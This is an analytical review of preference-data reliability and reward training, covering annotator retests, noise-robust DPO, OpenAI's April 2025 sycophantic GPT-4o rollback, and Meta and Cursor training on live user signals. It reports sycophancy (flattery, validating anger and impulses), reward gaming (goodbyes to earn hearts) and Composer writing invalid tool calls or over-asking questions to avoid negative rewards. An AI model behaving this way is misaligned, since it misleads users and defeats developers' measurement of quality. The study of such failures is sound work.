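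The implied flip rates may also be too high. Each of the 75 first votes favoured one side, so anyone who chose "about the same" the second time counted as having changed. Ties made up 18% of the judgments the researchers kept from the main study, so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other side.

Because of the retest, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences. It predicted 72.8% of them correctly. If 15% of those votes were slips, a model that predicted everyone's true preferences perfectly would still score about 85%.

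No larger retest of this kind seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though repeated items are common in other annotation work. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines annotators' agreement with themselves and with each other into a reliability score. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs of answers after a long delay and in reverse order, but the question was how similar the two answers were, not which was better.

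### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in existing data, including PRISM, a public data set of 8,011 conversations between people in many countries and 21 language models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), who describe the data set in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 participants, who took part in late 2023. Up to four models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn for the participant to rate. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider makes each person's ratings somewhat noisier than a simple choice would.

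PRISM links every rating to a participant, so Ghafouri and colleagues could search for people who had rated similar material more than once. They did the same with PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

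None of these percentages is a retest rate. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same answer, and 44 involved the same answer from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues examined those 44 closely but do not report how many identical items received similar scores, so a retest rate cannot be calculated from them.

A robustness check in the same paper makes the PRISM figures harder to interpret. In that check, 54.9% of 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent, and the rate stayed near 55% whether the prompts were loosely related or identical. Real self-contradiction should become rarer as the items become more alike. The check probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to rate differently. The median of 56.4% is close to this rate, so it may have the same problem.

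The 44 strict cases show that some people gave very different scores to the same text. One participant rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. However, some people may have given their differing scores at the same time. Several published examples come from the middle of a conversation, such as a reply to someone thanking the model for investment advice. Few people would type the same message twice, but after the opening message PRISM asked them to rate two answers from one model together, and these could have been identical. If so, scoring one at 100 and the other at 50 on the same screen would not reflect a change of mind.

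PluriHarms has no identical items. The researchers found seven pairs of similar requests and judged that only three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In the other four, they expected people to rate one request as more harmful. They classified 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" as differences of more than 15 points in the expected direction. The 281 comparisons between equivalent requests are a better measure of noise, and in 16.7% of them the two scores were more than 30 points apart.

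Two of the equivalent pairs illustrate the difference between noise and bias:

| Request, in two wordings | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average for each wording |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on the app and the reactor. Their differences nearly cancelled out for the app, but for the reactor the wording shifted the average by 15 points, and recruiting more annotators would not have removed that shift.

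Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure of inconsistency to decide which annotators to remove in their test of majority verdicts. This measure divides the spread of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the spread in random selections of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme will look inconsistent on this measure even if they never contradict themselves. This may partly explain why the "inconsistent" annotators were also more lenient.

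For new data sets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least twenty other items between the original and the repeat. Adding 500 repeats to a job of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each would cost $250. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With twenty repeats and a true agreement rate of 82%, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, which is good enough to spot someone voting at random but not to rank ordinary annotators.

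### How the arithmetic can mislead

People may remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose two fresh judgments agree 70% of the time, but after three days people recall and repeat their first vote in 40% of cases. Agreement will then be 82% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7). If they have forgotten their votes after three months, agreement will fall to 70%, and the formula will give a reversal rate of 19% even though no preferences have changed. Mixing the repeats with many other items makes recall harder, but a long session causes other problems. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* lists carelessness, distraction and a tendency to relax standards when tired.

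The formula also assumes slips are equally likely on every comparison, but they are probably more common on close calls. Suppose nobody slips on half of the comparisons, while votes on the other half agree only 64% of the time. Overall agreement is again 82%. A fall to 70% could mean that 12% of all preferences have reversed, if all the changes are among the clear cases, or 43%, if they are all among the close calls. Researchers can narrow this range by recording how strong each preference is and calculating agreement separately for strong and weak preferences.

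An automated judge in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, was also inconsistent on close calls. It rated 57 of 100 replies as usable, but only 46 when the developers ran it again on the same replies. Thirteen verdicts changed, all on borderline replies. For the total to fall by eleven, twelve of those must have changed from usable to unusable, so the errors were not independent of each other. Human raters may also be stricter on some days than others, in which case a hundred votes from one session are weaker evidence than a hundred votes from different days.

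Changes between sessions can also follow a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared repeat annotations that one expert made of three Sumerian myths, months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but labelled the parts differently, because the sequence of labels was much the same but shifted by one step. A calculation based on independent flips would count this single shift as many separate errors. Annotators may also improve with practice, so *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after a period of annotation work.

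A retest misses errors that people make every time. Someone who always prefers the longer answer will make the same choice both times. Reversing the order of the answers exposes a habit of choosing the one on the left, but other habits need their own tests.

### Training that corrects for a known flip rate

Developers can use an estimated flip rate to correct for noise during training. Chowdhury and colleagues introduced a version of DPO for this purpose, called robust DPO or rDPO. Let P be the probability of a vote for A over B that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the model's current scores. Ordinary DPO responds to a vote for A by reducing the loss L(A) = −log P, and to a vote for B by reducing L(B) = −log(1 − P). For a recorded vote for A, rDPO instead uses

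[(1 − e) L(A) − e L(B)] / (1 − 2e)

With a flip rate of 10%, this equals 1.125 L(A) − 0.125 L(B). If the voter really prefers A, the record shows A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Averaging the corrected losses over those two cases gives

0.9 × [1.125 L(A) − 0.125 L(B)] + 0.1 × [1.125 L(B) − 0.125 L(A)] = L(A)

The terms in L(B) cancel, leaving the loss that an error-free vote would have produced. Since the correction cannot distinguish slips from correct votes, it makes the model respond more strongly to both. It works because the correct votes outnumber the slips.

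An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the second loss instead of subtracting it: (1 − e) L(A) + e L(B). When the flip rate is 10%, this discourages the model from becoming more than 90% sure of any recorded choice. This limits the damage from a wrong vote, but the loss averaged over possible flips does not equal the loss that error-free votes would give.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these methods by training a small model to write positive film reviews. They used a separate program to score the reviews and supply the "true" preferences, then flipped 40% of those preferences at random. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.99 with the clean preferences. After the flips, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. Correcting a reward model in the same way raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94.

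This was a favourable test for rDPO. The researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and every vote was equally likely to flip. They also knew the flip rate, whereas developers have to estimate it. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. A retest would measure the flip rate more directly.

Later work no longer assumes a single flip rate. FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, uses a neural network to estimate each example's flip probability from its content and the relation between the two answers. This is more realistic, but single votes provide little information about these probabilities, since a modest majority may result from real disagreement or from frequent slips. Repeated judgments of the same pair could help distinguish the two.

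All of these corrections can make the estimate less accurate when errors favor the same answer. Suppose that 55% of people would prefer an accurate answer to a flattering one if they read both carefully, but that on each occasion one in five of them votes for the flattering answer. The other 45% always vote for the flattering answer, so the accurate answer gets 44% of the votes. In a retest, people agree with themselves 82% of the time, as in the first example, so a developer would conclude that the flip rate is about 10%. Correcting for that rate lowers the estimated support for the accurate answer from 44% to 42.5%.

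This happens because correcting for random flips moves every result further from an even split, which enlarges whatever majority the votes already had. The retest doesn't reveal the problem, because as many people switch from the accurate answer to the flattering one as switch the other way. Detecting the bias would require another method, such as fact-checking the answers or giving people more time to compare them.

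### Slips, or preferences formed on the spot

The calculations so far assume that people have a preference and sometimes fail to report it. Ghafouri and colleagues, drawing on decades of research into surveys and decisions, argue that people often have no settled preference to report. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question at different times. Experiments have also found that people may choose one option over another but give the second a higher score when rating them separately. On this view, people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever comes to mind.

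For example, one PRISM participant gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the person was thinking about. They classified 14 of the 44 strict cases as constructed preferences of this kind and another 25, including the greeting, as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference.

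The researchers inferred these classifications from the content, and they acknowledge that they could not observe what anyone was thinking. They treated ratings of greetings as non-attitudes because they saw no reason for anyone to have a preference about a greeting. Inattention or uncertainty about where "fine" belongs on an unnumbered slider would explain those ratings equally well. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. The reactor example supports their point about wording, but passing an attention check does not show that someone read every later item carefully.

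A group's preferences may be stable even when individuals' answers are noisy, which is another argument for the usual approach. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about the placement of advertisements in chatbot answers, then repeatedly divided the data into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. This is good evidence that random errors averaged out, but it does not rule out a shared bias, because an effect of wording or layout would appear in both halves.

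How often someone agrees with themselves doesn't show whether their changes of answer are mistakes. One person might always prefer A but choose B by mistake a quarter of the time, while another might have no fixed view and choose A three times out of four. Both vote for A 75% of the time, and two votes from either person agree 62.5% of the time. Correcting for a 25% flip rate would turn both records into 100% support for A, which would be right for the first person but would turn the second person's weak preference into a certainty.

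Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a stable 75% tendency can be useful for training, but they object to treating it like an answer that reflects no preference or depends on the question's wording. Researchers could separate some of these cases by showing people their two conflicting votes and asking them to look again without time pressure. If most people called one vote a mistake, correcting for slips would be justified. If they defended both votes, or changed sides again when the question was reworded, a developer would do better to record the preference as weak or change the question.

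Comparing agreement over short and long intervals can still be useful in either case, because constructed preferences, which people form on the spot, lower agreement after three days as well as after three months. But the comparison works only if the conditions stay the same. If a company rewords its question or redesigns its voting page between the two dates, constructed preferences may all shift together, and that shift could easily be mistaken for drift.

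## GPT-4o in April 2025: sincere approval that misled its developer

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the people who tried it before the release had liked it. Their approval was probably sincere and consistent, so checking for dishonest raters or asking the same people again would not have exposed the problem.

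### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its longer account of the incident. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

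By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

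The rollback did not remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the March version was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have undone gains in maths, science and coding.

### How a useful signal could tip the balance

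OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, follows the company's published guidelines, and is liked by users. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April version combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

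OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company called this an early assessment and did not report any test that removed the changes one at a time. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite, and said the cause was giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

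An invented example shows how changes that are harmless one at a time could do this together. Suppose the model can answer the café question candidly or flatteringly. The candid answer earns 0.8 from the primary reward and 0.5 from the thumbs reward, while the flattering answer earns 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary reward has weight w and the thumbs reward has the remaining 1 − w, the candid answer's lead is

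0.3w − 0.4(1 − w)

This is positive as long as w is above 0.57. Suppose w starts at 0.8 and three changes each reduce it by 0.1. Training still favours the candid answer after any one or two of the changes, but all three reduce w to 0.5, and training then favours flattery. A developer who tested each change separately would not see this reversal.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI tested the combined model on stored questions, and the results of these offline evaluations generally looked good. They covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations tested mainly for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according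 to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The A/B tests also favoured the new version. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts, but accounts differ on how clearly they expressed them. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some worried more about tone and style and some found the model's behaviour slightly "off". In the newspaper's account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to its over-the-top validation of users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts because the user data were good.

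Those data were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then included thumbs ratings among the measures in the A/B test. A model trained this way will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

Daily return rates may not be an independent check on ratings, because flattery, like usefulness, can bring people back. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company that chooses updates by A/B test implicitly selects models that retain users. If ratings and return visits are both biased towards flattery, agreement between them adds little evidence that a model is useful.

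### Why more votes would not have helped

If a company randomly assigns people to two versions over the same period, preference drift and pool change should affect both groups equally, so an A/B test can largely rule them out as causes of a difference in feedback. Chance is also an unlikely explanation at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI did not say how many people took part, but a thousandth of its 500 million weekly users would be half a million. It also did not report any dishonest voting. The test users probably liked the new version better, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat that preference as a sufficient measure of quality.

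More votes reduce noise but not bias. If b is the bias, s² is the variance of a single vote and n is the number of independent votes, the expected squared error of the average vote is

b² + s²/n

Suppose that users, on reflection, would approve of 72% of a plain model's answers and 68% of a flattering model's, but that flattery adds 8 points to immediate approval, raising the flattering model's expected score to 76%. With 100 votes on each model, the flattering one wins about 74% of tests, so the company has roughly a one-in-four chance of picking the better model by luck. With 1,000 votes each, the flattering model wins about 98% of the time, and with 10,000 it wins almost every time, so a larger sample makes the company more confident in the wrong choice.

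A frozen reference would not have revealed the bias either. If people have always overrated flattery, their ratings of a stored flattering answer will stay high and steady.

Calling the votes biased assumes that they should have measured something other than immediate pleasure. Someone who wanted encouragement and got it had a good reason to press thumbs-up, and the people who complained publicly about GPT-4o may not have been typical. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. Their complaints are evidence that many people value warmth, but they don't show whether the warmth was good for them. Researchers have since tried to find out by measuring approval alongside other outcomes.

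### Do people rate agreement more highly?

The largest set of controlled experiments is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. In all three experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies higher, became surer that they were right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Half of the messages participants wrote to the other person after an endorsing reply included an apology or admission of fault, compared with three quarters after a critical one.

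These experiments had no neutral condition, so people may have disliked criticism more than they enjoyed agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues therefore compared an affirming chatbot with one that presented several perspectives without taking sides (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Their main experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, including a control group that used no chatbot. Each of the other participants had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas, and the affirming group consistently found its conversations more helpful.

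In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model. One version put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly. Two hundred people discussed political topics with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written.

| Study | Comparison | Ratings | Other outcome |
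|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing and critical replies | Quality 9 to 15% higher for endorsing replies | Willingness to make amends 10 to 28% lower |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming and neutral chatbots | Affirming chatbot more helpful | Satisfaction with social life 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Naveed and Fain, discussions | Accuracy-first and default versions | Satisfaction 0.64 points lower out of 5 for accuracy-first | Opinions changed about equally often |
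| Naveed and Fain, emails | All four versions | (none reported) | No detectable difference in final quality |

In the main comparison of all three studies, people rated the more agreeable chatbot higher, but more sycophancy did not always raise ratings. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the default version and either sycophantic one. The default already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time on three sets of test questions, so approval may level off once a model is agreeable enough. But the study had only about fifty people per version, so it could have missed a small gain. Test users did prefer the April model to its predecessor, even though the predecessor was probably already sycophantic. OpenAI's test may have been large enough to detect a small preference for extra flattery, or users may have liked other changes.

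It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from agreement and how much from tone. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both at once, so the accuracy-first version may have scored badly because it sounded blunt. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately and found that it did not change how much endorsement affected people's judgment of themselves. Much of the harm in their setting therefore seems to come from what the reply says, so changing its tone would not fix it.

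### Evidence that separates approval from benefit

The most direct check on approval is whether answers are correct. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly push for a wrong answer on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test. The accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%. On a general-knowledge test without pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54.4%. A model can become far more sycophantic while its ordinary test scores barely change, which may be why OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good.

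Personal advice can't be checked against a set of correct answers, so researchers need another standard. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, eleven leading models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of these cases. The standard reflects one online community's norms, although the researchers got similar results with other people's judgments.

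Developers could also change who judges the answers. The newsletter Interconnects argues that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. An outside judge gains less from an answer that flatters someone else. But the judge must remain an outsider, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' research preferred replies that endorsed them even when they only imagined that the dispute was theirs.

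OpenAI promised in its first statement to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, but waiting before asking for a rating may not be enough to correct for sycophancy. In the three-week experiment, the affirming chatbot kept its advantage in helpfulness to the end, and its lead in making people feel understood grew. A company that averaged those ratings over the three weeks would still have chosen the sycophantic model. Ibrahim and colleagues found the difference in social satisfaction only because they asked about life outside the chat. The difference was small, and they had registered the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs replication.

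Thumbs ratings from real users suggest that hindsight helps mainly when people have acted on what a model told them. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But approval was well below average where users had already acted on Claude's words, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and remained above average where they had apparently come to believe something false.

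This pattern is consistent with people lowering their ratings only after they discover that advice has hurt them. The evidence is limited, because the classifier often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret what they did will give worse ratings. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. A company could get better evidence by asking a random sample of users a week later what they did with the advice and how it turned out.

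The share of rated conversations with a risk of distortion rose during 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. They suggest that as models improve and make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings about those mistakes, so emotional conversations make up more of the ratings. Thumbs data could then become more biased even if no individual user changed.

A broader training target seems to reduce the problem without solving it. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. This selection did not noticeably change how often replies encouraged users to hand over their judgment.

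### What OpenAI said it would change

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them. The promise to block releases addresses the April decision most directly, because it allows testers' judgment to outweigh favourable A/B results. *Optimizing ChatGPT for User Support* (2025), a third-party summary of a company post from that August, reports that OpenAI had changed how it uses feedback to emphasise long-term usefulness over whether an answer felt good at the time.

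OpenAI continued to value return visits. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to them because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff about competition and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The April version had also increased daily return visits, so this measure needs an independent check on why people come back.

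OpenAI has since published research on its alignment blog into the reasons behind people's choices. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) introduced CoVal, a data set that pairs contested prompts with written criteria for judging the answers. Scores based on these criteria predicted how other people ranked answers, and developers can inspect the criteria to see whether a crowd is rewarding accuracy or agreement. But people may not recognise their own taste for agreement. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", so scoring answers on a criterion such as "gives an honest opinion" could still reward flattery.

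## Meta and Cursor: models that learned to game live user signals

OpenAI did not report how GPT-4o would have behaved with less weight on its users' ratings. Meta has published such a comparison for heart reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. Cursor has described two occasions when its coding model, Composer, avoided bad rewards without doing better work. Both companies were reporting on their own systems and chose what to disclose.

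### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check that link, they compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active in their second week. They adjusted for how heavily people used the chatbot on the first day and found that a rate of heart reactions ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. These correlations do not mean that a model that drew more hearts would necessarily keep users longer, because people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

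The researchers then trained a reward model on a million messages from live conversations. Because hearts are so rare, they increased the share of messages with hearts to 10%. Given a message and up to ten earlier turns, the reward model estimates the chance that the message gets a heart, a score called P[Love]. On later conversations, it scored a message with a heart higher than one without a heart about 85% of the time.

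Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation did not show what would happen when it trained one to do so.

### Three weights in a live test

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and both scores came from reward models trained on annotators' choices. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the best-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

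| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The higher weight raised hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. The gain at the lower weight is less certain, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

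P[Love] still predicted the direction of the change in hearts after Meta trained on it, but more hearts did not mean better answers. The answers became more cheerful, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues also found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

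Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Training on P[Love] therefore favoured goodbyes, even in conversations that were not ending. When one user kept typing gibberish, the version trained with the higher weight on P[Love] repeatedly said goodbye.

The goodbyes explain little of the gain, however. If they kept earning hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would lift the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Filtering out the word "bye" would have removed the most visible change but left most of the gain.

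The model can also change the number of hearts per message by changing how long conversations last. If conversations shrink from ten messages to eight and users leave as many hearts as before, the rate rises by 25%. Han and colleagues don't report conversation length or return visits for the three groups, so it is unclear whether this happened.

They describe hearts as rising "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight, which they preferred, and by 16% at the higher one. Their method added the objectives together, so a gain in hearts could make up for a loss of helpfulness. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores high enough on helpfulness.

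### Meta's later restrictions on user signals

Another Meta team became more cautious about user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Users tended to skip rating an early clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, so a reward model trained on thumbs favoured long answers over questions. The share of positive ratings also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score the activity instead of the quality of the answer.

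Nie and colleagues concluded that predicted user reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They used these predictions only to help choose which of several sampled answers to train on, and relied mainly on a reward model trained on annotators' choices.

On users' conversations, that reward model scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. Judged only by the reward on users' conversations, version 12 would have looked like the company's best release, but in the live test, average engagement among people who used the characters fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning.

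### From Tab to Composer

Cursor had trained on live behaviour before Composer, with its Tab model. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

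0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns more by making a suggestion when p is above 25%, and by staying silent when it is below.

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), assuming the model had the same number of opportunities to make them. They benefited from fewer unwanted interruptions, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean they got 28% more useful code.

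In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor retrains Composer, its model for longer edits:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from people's use of the current version.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
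4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version, known as a checkpoint.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. Faster responses may also have reduced dissatisfied messages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better edits.

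### Two ways to escape a bad reward

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that the editor carries out. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then began to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward.

In the kind of training Jain describes, discarding an attempt has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model would succeed at a hard task 30% of the time. Trying has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a broken call, which is discarded and counts as zero, scores better. Training would therefore make broken calls more common on hard tasks, where users most need help. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns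 −1, trying has the higher expected reward.

The other failure involved legitimate behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never went away. According to Jackson and colleagues, the editing rate would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the trend in monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but has not published the new formula.

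Tab's reward also makes doing nothing the safe option, but this is deliberate. A programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, whereas someone who has asked Composer for an edit still needs it.

Tencent's code-completion system trains on what programmers finally write, so a model can't avoid the training by staying silent. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The system waits until a programmer has finished with a gap in the code, then treats whatever now fills it as the correct answer, after another language model cuts it to a suitable length. Dong and colleagues report that acceptance of suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. However, the final code includes suggestions that programmers accepted, perhaps carelessly, so the system may partly be learning from its own output.

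### When feedback improves just after an update

In a hypothetical example, a coding model makes one edit for each of 100 requests. Users keep 90% of the edits on the 80 easy requests and 40% on the 20 hard ones, or 80 edits in all. After an update, the model asks a question instead of making an edit on each hard request. Users now keep 72 of 80 edits, so the share kept rises from 80% to 90% even though they get eight fewer usable edits. Someone who saw only the share might conclude that the model had improved or that users had become more lenient. They could find the real cause by also checking the number of edits, which fell from 100 to 80.

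A change in feedback just after an update may therefore result from a change in the model's behavior, so a company should track that behavior as well as users' reactions. Meta's training on hearts made follow-up questions rarer, and Composer's reward made clarifying questions more common. Neither change is evidence that users' preferences about questions had changed.

As with OpenAI's A/B tests, leaving some randomly chosen users on the old version can rule out preference drift as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the new version is better. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that, because users change their prompts in response to a model's earlier answers, a model can raise its score by leading them to submit prompts on which it does well, without improving on any given prompt. If Composer's questions taught programmers to give it only small jobs, they would keep more of its edits.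 Running both versions on the same stored tasks would expose this.

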